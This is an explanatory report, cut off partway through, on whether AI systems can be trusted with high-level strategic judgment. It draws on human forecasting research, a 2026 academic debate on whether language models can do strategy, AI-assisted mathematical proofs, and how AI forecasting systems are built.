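# Can AI systems be trusted with high-level strategic judgment?

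## What strategic judgment is and how far human experts can be trusted with it

Strategic judgment means choosing among courses of action whose consequences are large, delayed and uncertain, when no agreed method gives the answer. Company executives, investors, policy analysts, generals and some newspaper columnists do it. Large language models, the text-trained programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do a version of it too. A user can ask one whether to enter a market or how a ministry should divide its budget, and get a researched recommendation. This report calls a system built on such models for this purpose an AI adviser. It is hard to settle whether an AI adviser deserves the trust that people give a good human expert, mostly because strategic advice is hard to check. A company can't repeat a merger to test the advice behind it, the way anyone can test an AI-written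 program by running it.

In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* (February 2025), Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting and decision-analysis tools at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, used the term "AI intellectuals" for software that can carry out high-level strategic analysis, make complex judgments, offer insights comparable to those of human intellectuals, and do sophisticated research and decision-making. Such software could give good answers to questions like which public companies would do best to fire their chief executives, what strategic mistakes Microsoft is making if it aims to maximise its market value, and which systems of government do most for economic development. Gooen argues that developers can build it from existing AI, with careful prompting and ordinary software around the models, and that hardly anyone is trying.

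Part of his case is that human experts have few advantages over AI in strategic judgment. He argues that the commentators he and his readers most trust rely on public information and careful analysis, which a machine can also do. Executives, he says, mostly spend under 20% of their time on high-level strategy and got their jobs for many other skills. He gives no source for the 20%, and he presents the essay as a collection of thoughts, with hard data to come later.

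The ambition to automate strategic judgment is much older than language models. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) recounts a 1943 lunch at Bell Labs where Alan Turing told the engineer Claude Shannon that he had no interest in developing a powerful brain. He wanted "just a mediocre brain", like that of the president of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, which could take in facts about stocks and commodity prices and say whether to buy or sell. The joke implies that an executive's judgment is mediocre, which is roughly Gooen's point.

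Strategic judgment involves several tasks, and a system could be good at one and poor at the rest. Suppose a board is deciding whether to fire its chief executive. Its adviser has to frame the problem by working out whether the trouble is the chief executive, the board, or a shrinking market. The adviser then has to find the options, which might include splitting the role or selling a division, and predict what each would lead to, which is called strategic foresight. The adviser also has to weigh the predicted results, since a move that raises the share price may eliminate four thousand jobs, and a forecast can't determine how much that matters. Finally, the adviser has to recommend something firmly enough that the board can act on it, while still stating the doubts.

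Most of the hard evidence about strategic judgment, in both people and machines, concerns prediction, because predictions can eventually be checked against outcomes. For instance, Csaszar and colleagues had language models and managers rank live crowdfunding projects, and several of the models did better than the managers. Framing may well matter more to whether a company succeeds, but it is much harder to score.

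### The record of human forecasters

Saying that an AI system is as good as a human expert means little until someone measures how good the experts are. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, spent almost 20 years doing this, collecting some 28,000 predictions from about 280 people whose work involved forecasting, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*, each expert saw three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and rated the likelihood of each from 0 to 10, with the ratings adding up to 10.

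Tetlock published the results in 2005. According to Gardner and Tetlock's summary in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), the average expert did only slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than a crude rule that always predicted more of the same. Formal statistical models beat everybody. Experts with doctorates, professorships or Nobel Prizes did hardly any better than an attentive reader of a good newspaper would.

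Some of the experts did show skill, though. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs" and "foxes", labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs applied one big idea everywhere, often called things certain or impossible, and did worse than random guessing would have. Foxes drew on many sources, often said "maybe" and "however", and beat random guessing, and sometimes the crude rule, by a modest margin. The two groups did not differ in ideology, qualifications or access to classified information. A client who picks the adviser who sounds surest will therefore tend to pick a hedgehog. Clients also could not look up the foxes by name, because Tetlock had to promise wary professionals anonymity before they would take part, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014).

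Comparisons like these need a scoring rule, usually the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster stated and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If the event does not happen, the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

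Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected score under this rule. Someone who believes 80% and reports 80% can expect an average score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. If the same person reports 100% to sound decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) calls the Brier rule "strictly proper", meaning that forecasters do best by reporting what they truly believe.

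Calibration is a narrower measure of how well a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. But a calibrated forecaster can still be useless. Suppose that 50 out of 100 events will happen. Ann says 50% every time and is perfectly calibrated. Ben says 80% for fifty of the events, of which forty happen, and 20% for the other fifty, of which ten happen. Ben is also perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is better (0.16 against Ann's 0.25) because he can tell likely events from unlikely ones.

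Tetlock later used this score to look for people who were reliably good at forecasting. From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament among five academic teams. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), it drew more than 25,000 forecasters and well over a million predictions on matters such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won each year by a wide margin, according to *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues). After the first year, it grouped the top 2% of its forecasters, known as superforecasters, into elite teams.

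*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years running, across hundreds of questions. This suggests skill, because the scores of forecasters who were only lucky should fall back towards the average the next year. Some of the skill can also be taught. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11%. Superforecasters averaged about 0.07, after halving the figures in Tetlock's *How much better can we get* to match the scale used here. Someone would get the same score by giving a 74% probability to the actual outcome of every question.

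These results changed the human standard, but two cautions apply. First, superforecasters are popularly believed to have beaten intelligence analysts who had classified information, but Good Judgment, the company that now sells their forecasts, has since said that it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Yagudin, 2022) accepts that teams of top forecasters beat large crowds and simple statistical rules, but treats the claim that they beat domain experts as a separate one that needs its own evidence. Second, a four-year tournament cannot score a forecast about what happens in ten years, and its organisers had already done the framing by writing questions with clear answers. AI forecasters now compete on similar questions, so the same limits apply to them.

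### When experience helps

Few executives put numbers on their forecasts. They rely on experience, on a sense of having seen a similar situation before, and that sense is sometimes excellent. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman made his name by demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment. Another psychologist, Gary Klein, studied fire commanders who made good decisions in seconds without comparing options. In 2009 the two tried to write down where they disagreed about intuition and found that they mostly agreed.

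Kahneman and Klein concluded in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that intuition is recognition. It becomes reliable only if the environment is regular enough to contain cues that predict what happens next, and if the person has had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could spot infants with dangerous infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not explain how. Picking individual stocks does not meet the first condition, because the price would already reflect any useful public cue. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same class, with close to zero predictability.

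An executive deciding on a large acquisition has very poor feedback to learn from. She may make only a few acquisitions in a career, whereas a surgeon does the same operation many times. The result takes years to show, and by then it also reflects interest rates, rivals' mistakes and the skill of whoever ran the merged company. Nobody can see how the company would have done without the acquisition. The environment is not very regular either, because competitors respond to the move. Most decisions that people call strategic share these features to some extent.

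Klein and Kahneman disagree about how far executives should trust their intuitions in strategic decisions. In the McKinsey Quarterly interview *Strategic decisions*, Klein said that market entry, mergers and research spending are not high-validity environments but have enough structure for executives to listen to their intuitions. Kahneman was warier, because an executive can feel sure of a product without having asked whether a rival is already ahead with the same one. Klein's view has some support in the 2009 paper, which lists warfare, along with poker, as a setting where good moves reliably improve the odds although nobody can be sure of winning. Parts of business competition may well be similar.

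They fully agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether a judgment is right. People feel sure when the story they have in mind is coherent, whether or not the evidence for it is good. As a young army psychologist in Israel, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he knew how each would turn out. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but his conviction did not fade. Organisations can make this worse. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that companies tend to promote lucky risk-takers, and that everyone, including the risk-takers, then mistakes their luck for wisdom. Experts can also be good at one part of their work and bad at another without noticing. A financial analyst may be good at judging whether a firm will do well but have no skill at judging whether its shares are cheap.

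In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with simple statistical formulas. The formulas predicted better in almost every case. A meta-analysis in 2000 of 136 such comparisons found that the formula did better in 63, the human did better in 8, and there was no real difference in 65. Kahneman and Klein attributed much of the formulas' advantage to their consistency.

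### Choosing experts one cannot check

People still have to take advice, usually on matters where they cannot judge the reasoning. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice could be justified in believing one expert over another, and listed five kinds of evidence: how the experts argue, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and appraisals, their interests or biases, and their track records.

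Hearing experts argue is of limited help to novices, who often cannot assess the premises. When they can't, they have to judge how well each side debates, by whether one answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman thought this gave novices some evidence, but warned that polish can be mistaken for mastery. That warning applies to language models, whose answers are very polished.

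Agreement among experts adds evidence only to the extent that they reached their views independently, as Goldman shows with Bayes's rule. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4. If an equally good expert independently reaches the same view, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, for a total of 16. But a follower who would have agreed with her whether or not the claim was true multiplies the odds by 1, so adding ten more such followers changes nothing. For the same reason, agreement among five AI advisers trained on much the same text may be weaker evidence than agreement among five independent experts.

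Credentials consist of other experts' opinions, so an outsider who relies on them must still judge whether those experts can be trusted. An expert's interests are often easier for an outsider to see, and they can matter a great deal. Goldman cites a review of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those that drug companies paid for.

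Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence of expertise. A novice may be unable to assess a prediction when an expert makes it but able to check it later. Almost nobody today could work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. A novice can therefore tell, without learning any astronomy, that an astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must have some expertise.

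Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that people do use these cues, but that novices lack the expertise to use them well in an ongoing dispute. One has to know the field to tell whether a consensus is independent. Track records are no more useful when the experts dispute what counts as success, as economists and epidemiologists did over lockdowns. Levy gives the example of a car mechanic. If the new brake pads work, the driver knows that the mechanic can fit them, but not whether the old ones needed replacing.

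A company that has paid for strategic advice is in a very similar position. A smooth reorganisation shows that the consultants can reorganise a company, but not whether it needed reorganising. Ordinary people may never be able to see for themselves whether a board was right to fire its chief executive. Goldman's cue still works for the predictive part of the job, if the adviser makes forecasts that are clear enough to score. Most human strategists have never done this, while an AI adviser can do it thousands of times at little cost, which may be the most useful difference between them.

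### Three separate questions

Discussions of whether to trust an AI adviser usually conflate three questions that can have different answers. The first is whether the system judges well. The second is whether anyone can tell, which depends partly on tests. Gooen suggests several, from forecasting to strategy games. The third is whether people will rely on the system to the right degree, without ignoring good advice or deferring to bad advice.

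Tetlock's foxes had a modest skill that nobody could have demonstrated before he began scoring forecasts against outcomes. Even when people know that forecasts are bad, they may keep relying on them. Gardner and Tetlock tell a story about the economist Kenneth Arrow, who as a young statistician in the Second World War found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless and told his superiors so. They replied that the commanding general knew this but needed the forecasts "for planning purposes".

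## Arguments over whether a language model can do strategy

Kenneth Arrow could show that the army's weather forecasts were worthless by comparing them with the actual weather a month later. Strategic advice can seldom be tested this clearly, which is why much of the dispute over AI advisers has been about theory, particularly whether a language model could do strategy at all.

Seven scholars debated whether a language model can do strategy at a conference in Utah in August 2025, and the journal *Strategy Science* printed their essays in March 2026. In *Can AI Do Strategy?*, Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues (2026) did not agree on an answer. Todd Zenger, who moderated the debate and wrote the introduction, thought the essays showed deep disagreement about what strategy is.

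### Felin's case against

Teppo Felin of the University of Utah argues that AI cannot do strategy because of the way it is built. He defines strategy as forming a new causal theory of how a particular company can create value, often one that others think is wrong. Because language models learn statistical patterns from past text, Felin concludes that they can restate and recombine what people already believe, but cannot form a new theory or judge one.

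Felin illustrates this with a thought experiment he developed with Matthias Holweg of Oxford. Suppose a language model existed in 1633, about when Galileo was defending the theory that the earth goes round the sun, and was trained on all the scientific text written up to then. Felin says that if someone asked the model about that theory, it would answer that the theory was delusional and wrong, because it would mirror the orthodox views in its training text.

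The example proves less than it seems to. All the scientific text of 1633 would include Copernicus's book of 1543 and Galileo's own *Dialogue*, published the year before, so the model would have had the case for the new theory as well as the case against. Whether it sided with the majority would depend on whether it could weigh arguments or only count them, which is the point in dispute. Most learned people in 1633 would have given the orthodox answer too. Galileo also had a telescope, and the model had no way to look at anything. (Researchers have since trained models only on old texts, so a real version of the experiment is now possible.)

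Felin and Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need*, give a deeper version of the argument. People can hold a belief that the existing data do not support, and use the theory behind it to choose which experiment to try. Their example is heavier-than-air flight. Someone going by the record of failed machines would have given up, but a theory of why they failed gave people a reason to build a test and collect new data. Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, another of the debaters, uses the same example for the opposite purpose, pointing out that the Wright brothers built on 30 years of earlier research and failure. Both descriptions can be true. The brothers drew on earlier work but had to decide which parts of it to trust, and the dispute is over whether a machine could make that kind of decision.

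Felin also objects that models learn what works on average, while a strategist has to decide about one company. He cites Paul Meehl to argue that correlations across a population often explain little about a single case. Meehl is an odd source for this, because his review found that simple formulas did well against clinicians at prediction. Still, predicting a case is different from explaining it, and a company that wants to change its prospects needs some explanation of them.

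Felin's argument about disagreement is stronger. If every investor can see that a company is valuable, its price will already be high, so large profits tend to go to people who are right when others are wrong. Felin cites Gius's study of venture competitions, which found that disagreement among the judges was one of the best predictors of a startup's success. Suppose three judges score one startup 7, 7 and 7, and another 10, 10 and 1. Both average 7, so a system that reports only averages would hide the disagreement. But a program could put the same question to a model under many different assumptions and report the spread of answers as well as the average. None of the debaters offers evidence on whether that spread would be as informative as disagreement among human judges.

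Felin's last argument is about creativity. Defenders of AI often say that it can combine far more ideas than any person can keep in mind. Felin replies that the number of possible combinations is astronomical and nearly all are useless. He argues that people use theories to decide which combinations are worth trying. A model has only the record of which things have gone together before, so he expects it either to stay close to old combinations or to search blindly.

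### McBride's "mean articulation machines"

In *Mean Articulation Machines* (2026), Russ McBride of the University of California, Merced, gives a mechanism for this pessimism. A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next word or part of a word and then choosing one. Training gives common patterns high probabilities, and the usual methods of choosing rarely pick an unlikely option. If 90% of the training text says that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* and 10% says Marlowe did, the model will almost always answer Shakespeare. McBride calls such models "mean articulation machines" because they express the average of what people have written on a subject.

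His best evidence comes from tests that McCoy and colleagues published in 2023. Models could decode a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, a shift that is common in online text. They failed when the shift was 2 or 8 places, although the rule is the same. Someone who understood the rule would have decoded all three.

McBride thinks models have some use in strategy. He ranks strategic tasks by difficulty and puts most of them at the easy end, including summarising research, applying a standard framework to a company's position, and suggesting a loyalty programme to a maker of home fitness equipment. He considers causal reasoning harder. He puts decisions under real uncertainty and long-range planning at the hard end, along with the hardest task, which is coming up with true ideas that contradict several things everyone believes.

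McBride's main example of that last kind is the iPhone. In 2006 the phone industry agreed that a smartphone needed a keyboard or stylus, a removable battery, a lightweight operating system and a plastic screen, and that an expensive one also needed a fast 3G connection. Apple rejected all five requirements at once. McBride says a model trained on the text of 2006 would have designed a somewhat better BlackBerry.

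Suppose, for illustration, that such a model gave each of Apple's five choices an independent 5% chance. It would propose all five together about once in 3.2 million attempts (0.05⁵). A person who asks once almost certainly won't see that design, but a program that generates designs by the million probably will. The difficulty is then recognising the good design among millions of others, most of them terrible. McBride himself makes the similar point that anyone can tell a model to reject an accepted belief, but nobody knows in advance which one to reject.

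Human experts failed this test too. Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, laughed at the iPhone, and Nokia's analysts listed the missing keyboard as a weakness. McBride also picked his example knowing that it had succeeded. Companies that defied convention and went bankrupt are less memorable, but a fair test of contrarian judgment would have to include them.

### Csaszar's case for search and checking

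Felipe Csaszar of the University of Michigan, one of the researchers behind the crowdfunding study, thinks AI can do strategy if people design the right system around it. He defines strategy as choosing present actions that create superior future value, and divides it into three processes. Representation is the decision-maker's picture of the problem, including which rivals and costs matter. Search is finding possible courses of action, and aggregation is combining different people's judgments. Human limits restrict all three. A board can keep only a few variables in mind, considers only a handful of options, and may give way to its most forceful member.

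Csaszar regards a chief executive asking a chatbot "What should I do?" as a caricature of AI strategy. He envisions systems in which language models are components, like transistors in a circuit. Over many rounds, one model might propose a plan, a second criticize it, a third simulate the competitors and a fourth simulate the customers.

He adds that the part of the system that judges options need not be very good. Chess programs became superhuman by combining a fairly rough evaluation of each position with a search through an enormous number of them. The arithmetic behind this is simple. Suppose that the true values of a company's possible moves follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. If a judge picks the option with the highest estimate, its expected true value is

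*expected value of the pick = r × M(n)*,

where *r* is the correlation between the judge's estimates and the true values, and *M(n)* is the expected highest score among *n* random draws from the curve. An excellent human judge with *r* = 0.8 who compares five options can expect 0.8 × 1.16 = 0.93. A crude evaluator with *r* = 0.3 that compares a thousand options can expect 0.3 × 3.24 = 0.97, and with a million options it can expect 0.3 × 4.86 = 1.46.

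This works only if the evaluator's errors are random. If it overrates fashionable-sounding plans, a search through a million plans will turn up the most fashionable-sounding one, and searching further will make the choice worse. Chess also has advantages that business lacks. The program can calculate exactly which position each move produces, and the rules determine who has won. A company that cuts its prices does not know what its rivals will do next.

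Csaszar accepts much of this, so his yes is conditional. Any learning system needs feedback on whether it is doing better or worse, and strategy, unlike chess, mostly does not yet provide it. He therefore wants strategy scholars to make their subject verifiable by building tests, ranging from predictions of share-price reactions to expert grading of plans.

Gooen thinks people overstate this obstacle. AI has improved at parts of programming that are hard to verify, such as keeping code simple and writing clear documentation, and he proposes partial checks for strategy, such as asking a system to predict what particular experts would conclude after deliberating. The programming example is weaker than he suggests, because a developer can quickly discard code that doesn't run before judging its style. In a strategic plan, only the facts and arithmetic can be checked this way.

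### What the mathematical results of 2026 show about novelty

Felin and McBride both made general claims about what models can create, and a mathematical proof soon tested those claims. In a paper that appeared in March 2026, McBride wrote that language models with their current architecture "will never make scientific or strategic breakthroughs." On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with the company's model, Claude.

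Two earlier results had already challenged the sceptics' view. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had made progress on a related problem about primes after someone asked it to try the Riemann hypothesis itself. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American that the problem had needed "a new real idea" and that the result seemed to provide one. On 6 October, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), that proof used hidden connections between old concepts, although mathematicians had long expected it to need new ones.

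The October proof answers Felin's argument about recombination quite directly. From an enormous number of possible combinations of familiar ideas, the model found one that worked. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating said it used things people had toyed with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together.

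It is less clear how much of the full Riemann proof is new. Keating's first impression was that it used "completely different ingredients" from the October proof, while Maynard thought it too early to say how much was deep theory-building and how much existing technique. In November, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London said that mathematicians knew the proof was correct but did not know what it was. Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley published a six-page account of the central argument for human readers on 2 December, according to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026).

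Sceptics can still say that a person was in charge. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge built on the work of Sergei Stepanov, who proved something similar in an easier area of mathematics in 1969. Stepanov used a method from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a series of transformations, and Claude worked out how many the series needed. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that many mathematicians see this as "centaur science", meaning discoveries that neither people nor machines could have made alone. That fits the view of scholars who expect people and AI to do strategy together. It doesn't support Felin's claim that a model cannot go beyond what its training text contains, because Alpöge credits Claude with the crucial steps.

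McBride's better defence is that the proof overturned no belief about primes. As Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* points out, mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true. His prediction about science has failed, but his hardest category, cases like the iPhone where the right answer looked wrong to nearly everyone, remains largely untested.

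The results are weaker evidence about strategy than about novelty, because a computer can check a proof. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a program can verify. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program checks the logic for gaps, and that versions of this core exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. Lean's developers confirmed the proof within a day, although nobody could have read it. An AI system working on a proof can therefore make any number of wrong guesses and lose only computing time, whereas a board gets only one try at firing its chief executive.

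*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of the dangers of AI, as expecting the methods behind the proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability will not spread far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Most strategic judgment can't be definitely tested, so even if Yudkowsky is right, the proof gives little reason to expect AI to give excellent advice on a merger.

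Mathematicians also had an agreed statement of their problem to check against, which a company in trouble does not have. Lean can confirm that an argument establishes the statement at the top of a file, but not that the statement is the Riemann hypothesis. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the reviewers used two independent tools to confirm that the statement matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. They could do this because Riemann had stated the problem in 1859 and others had since written it out in code.

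### Judgment, conflict and responsibility inside organisations

Mari Sako of Oxford bases her essay on that difference. She compares strategists to doctors and lawyers, who classify a problem, reason about it and then act on it. An adviser on an acquisition, for example, collects the financial information, applies finance theory and recommends how to structure the deal. Sako expects machines to take over much of the first two steps, but she thinks the recommendation needs professional judgment. All three steps also depend on someone having framed the problem, she notes, and clients do not provide a ready-made one as exams do.

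She calls framing a quintessentially human activity, but her evidence doesn't support so strong a claim. Claude's August result came about when the model was asked for one thing and found something else worth proving. Although this falls far short of telling a board that its real problem isn't the chief executive, it suggests that framing is more likely to be a difficult skill than an exclusively human one.

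Gooen dismisses all claims that people have some "secret sauce" that machines cannot copy, including the claims that AI can't handle deep uncertainty, come up with questions or have original ideas. He replies that he has rarely seen anyone argue for these claims rigorously, and that he would bet against them. That may have been a fair response to casual scepticism, but it does not answer Felin, who does give an argument. The mathematical results are stronger evidence against the claim about originality than Gooen's reply is.

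Jessica Hullman of Northwestern University argues more moderately for human oversight, partly on grounds of reliability. She cites research showing that models' consistency and calibration have not kept pace with their capabilities, and that models are surprisingly poor at noticing missing information. A model might summarise every document in a merger file without noticing that the pension accounts are missing. Further training can help where good records of outcomes exist, as they may for marketing campaigns. But Hullman says it is unclear what correct answers in the training data would look like for a decision to stake the company on a new kind of product.

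Hullman's other argument would hold even if models were perfectly reliable. She argues that companies often work out what they want while planning, and that managers who don't understand a plan's assumptions can't tell whether it serves their goals. This is a good reason for people to stay involved, but a weaker reason for them to validate every key step, as she wants, since clients of human consultants check much less than that.

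Lakhani objects that the critics hold AI to a standard no person meets. Executives, he says, rarely apply formal causal logic, so the right comparison is with a fallible human expert. He cites a study in which experienced dentists reading X-rays had false-positive rates of about 31% and missed about 49% of the disease that was there. (Lakhani says they were looking for cavities, but the title of the study he cites refers to periapical disease, which affects the tissue around the tip of a tooth's root.)

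Lakhani is right about the comparison, but nobody has the data to make it. Researchers could calculate the dentists' error rates because they had an answer to compare each reading with. No one knows what share of the acquisitions that consultants or AI recommend are false positives. Evidence that people judge badly also doesn't show that AI judges well. In Lakhani's own experiment with consultants, GPT-4 improved their work on some tasks and worsened it on others.

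James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, is more worried about how AI delivers its advice. He reports that models trained to reach correct answers develop something like an argument between different points of view as they reason, with more conflict on harder problems. Good management teams also keep up substantive disagreement, he says, but commercial AI products hide the models' argument and present one polished recommendation. In his group's experiments, people who received a single credible-sounding recommendation felt confident but were poor at telling true new information from false. People did better, but felt less confident, when the researchers biased the AI for or against the person's initial view.

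Evans would therefore have AI systems show a board several conflicting cases. This partly answers Felin, who thinks models flatten disagreement. Several copies of one model arguing with each other may well raise objections the board had missed. But by Goldman's point about independence, their agreement would be only weak evidence that they are right.

Aaron Chatterji of Duke University, who was also OpenAI's chief economist when the essays appeared, notes that besides producing analysis, strategists persuade colleagues, fit a plan to the rest of the company and answer for the result. He expects people to insist that a human be accountable, whatever AI can do. Sako similarly separates whether AI could do strategy from whether it should. A perfect forecasting record would not settle whether AI should do strategy, because that question concerns whom people want to hold responsible.

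### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Evidence could settle much of the dispute. Csaszar predicts that people with AI will beat people without it on strategic tasks with verifiable outcomes, and that groups of models that debate will beat a single prompt. Both predictions can be tested, as can Felin's claim about disagreement. Researchers could have models and experts assess new ventures before the results are known, then compare their accuracy on the ventures they disagreed about.

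His claim about novelty is harder to test, because a critic can always call a model's surprising output a recombination of old material. Lakhani would say the same of most human innovation. McBride concedes that no existing test measures whether any system, "human or machine", can reliably produce deeply new ideas. Until someone specifies a test that human strategists pass, the claim that models lack this ability has little content.

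Other disagreements depend on what "strategy" means. Felin defines it as constructing new theories, which would exclude much of executives' daily work. Csaszar's definition covers any choice of actions that creates superior future value, so a model that predicts product launches well already has part of the skill. Sako attributes much of the disagreement to these differences in definition.

Competition is another unstated part of the definition of strategy. The strategy theorist Jay Barney and his colleagues argue that AI can't provide a lasting advantage, because every company can buy the same tool. Csaszar replies that everyone could use the internet in 1995 too, yet Amazon and Google saw its possibilities sooner and built lasting advantages. Whoever is right, the objection matters only to someone who needs an answer that rivals don't have. A health ministry dividing its budget, for example,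 can benefit from good advice even if other ministries get the same advice.

The two sides are also often discussing different systems, so both could be right. McBride's mechanism describes what a model tends to write when someone asks it a question. Csaszar describes a program that calls models thousands of times, tests their proposals and discards most of them.

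## How AI forecasters and strategic advisers are built

Programs of the kind Csaszar describes already exist, mostly for forecasting, though they call models dozens of times per question rather than thousands. Such a program, called a scaffold, makes a language model search the web, split up a question, use tools and combine several answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024) describes an early example. Researchers at Berkeley connected a version of GPT-4 to news search, had it predict each outcome several times and averaged the predictions. Today's forecasters work in much the same way, with better models and more steps. A strategic adviser needs further parts, and developers have built far fewer of those.

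### From a question to a probability

One of the most accurate systems belongs to a company called Cassi. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds (January 2026), describes its method. The only source for that description is Cassi's own account to the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a public test called ForecastBench.

Before Cassi's system can start, someone has to state the question precisely. ForecastBench does this for its entrants, but an executive who asks whether an expansion into Brazil would work has to define "work". The executive might ask whether the Brazilian subsidiary will report an operating profit for 2028. But a precise question can miss what the executive really wants to know. This one ignores the possibility that the expansion loses money but keeps a rival out.

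Cassi's program then has a model write sub-questions and search queries. For the Brazilian expansion, these might cover import taxes, rivals' prices and the exchange rate. The program sends the queries to Tavily, a search service for AI systems, and keeps only relevant, recent results.

A system that researches the wrong sub-questions may never find the fact that matters. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a question about whether Brazil's lower house would pass a long-stalled recycling bill by the end of 2025. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 made 17 searches, nearly all about bill numbers and procedure, and estimated a 30% chance of passage. It did not look into why the government might want the bill passed at that time. Brazil was about to host COP30, the UN climate summit, and the house approved the bill 12 days before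 the summit opened. In a second run, the agent found information about the summit but still estimated only a 35% chance.

The agent had relied too heavily on a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. The bill had come up for a vote many times without getting one. Most good forecasts still start from a base rate. *Classification and Method Selection*, a superforecaster's account of his own bot, uses the example of snow in New York on Christmas Day 2026. Measurable snow has fallen there on about 20% of past Christmas Days, so the forecast starts near 20% and moves with that year's conditions. The comparison group is harder to choose for a merger, because mergers in the same industry, of the same size or by the same chief executive may all have different success rates.

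Cassi's description does not mention a separate base-rate step. Once the program has its evidence, two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and produces a final forecast. The AI company xAI told the institute that it used a simpler method, generating eight forecasts with its Grok model and averaging them.

Averaging the forecasts from several runs helps because the averaged forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average of the separate scores. Suppose one run gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it 90%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085. The averaged forecast of 75% scores 0.0625, and lower is better. However, averaging can't remove a mistake that all the runs share.

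If the question also trades on a prediction market, Cassi's program compares its forecast with the market price. When the two differ a lot, a model reviews the forecast and can revise it. This step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. It would be of little use to a board considering a secret acquisition, because no prediction market would cover that question. Scores that include market prices therefore probably overstate how well a system would perform as a strategic adviser.

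Many developers add a statistical correction at the end. If events that a system gave a 90% chance have happened only 80% of the time, the correction lowers its future 90% forecasts towards 80%. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that one such correction improved tournament bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. Cassi omits this step because it finds that current models are already well calibrated.

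### A forecast about the common cold

In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes trying FutureSearch's commercial forecaster. He wanted to know the chances of success for a project, started by some Silicon Valley philanthropists, to end respiratory infections such as colds. To make the question precise, he asked how likely the rate of colds in the United States was to halve by 2040.

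Within two minutes the system had started three subagents (model runs that each research part of a question) and read 16 websites. At that point it was checking whether a technical standard for cleaning indoor air could spread to ordinary homes. After five minutes it gave a forecast of 7%, which cost $8 and listed 212 sources.

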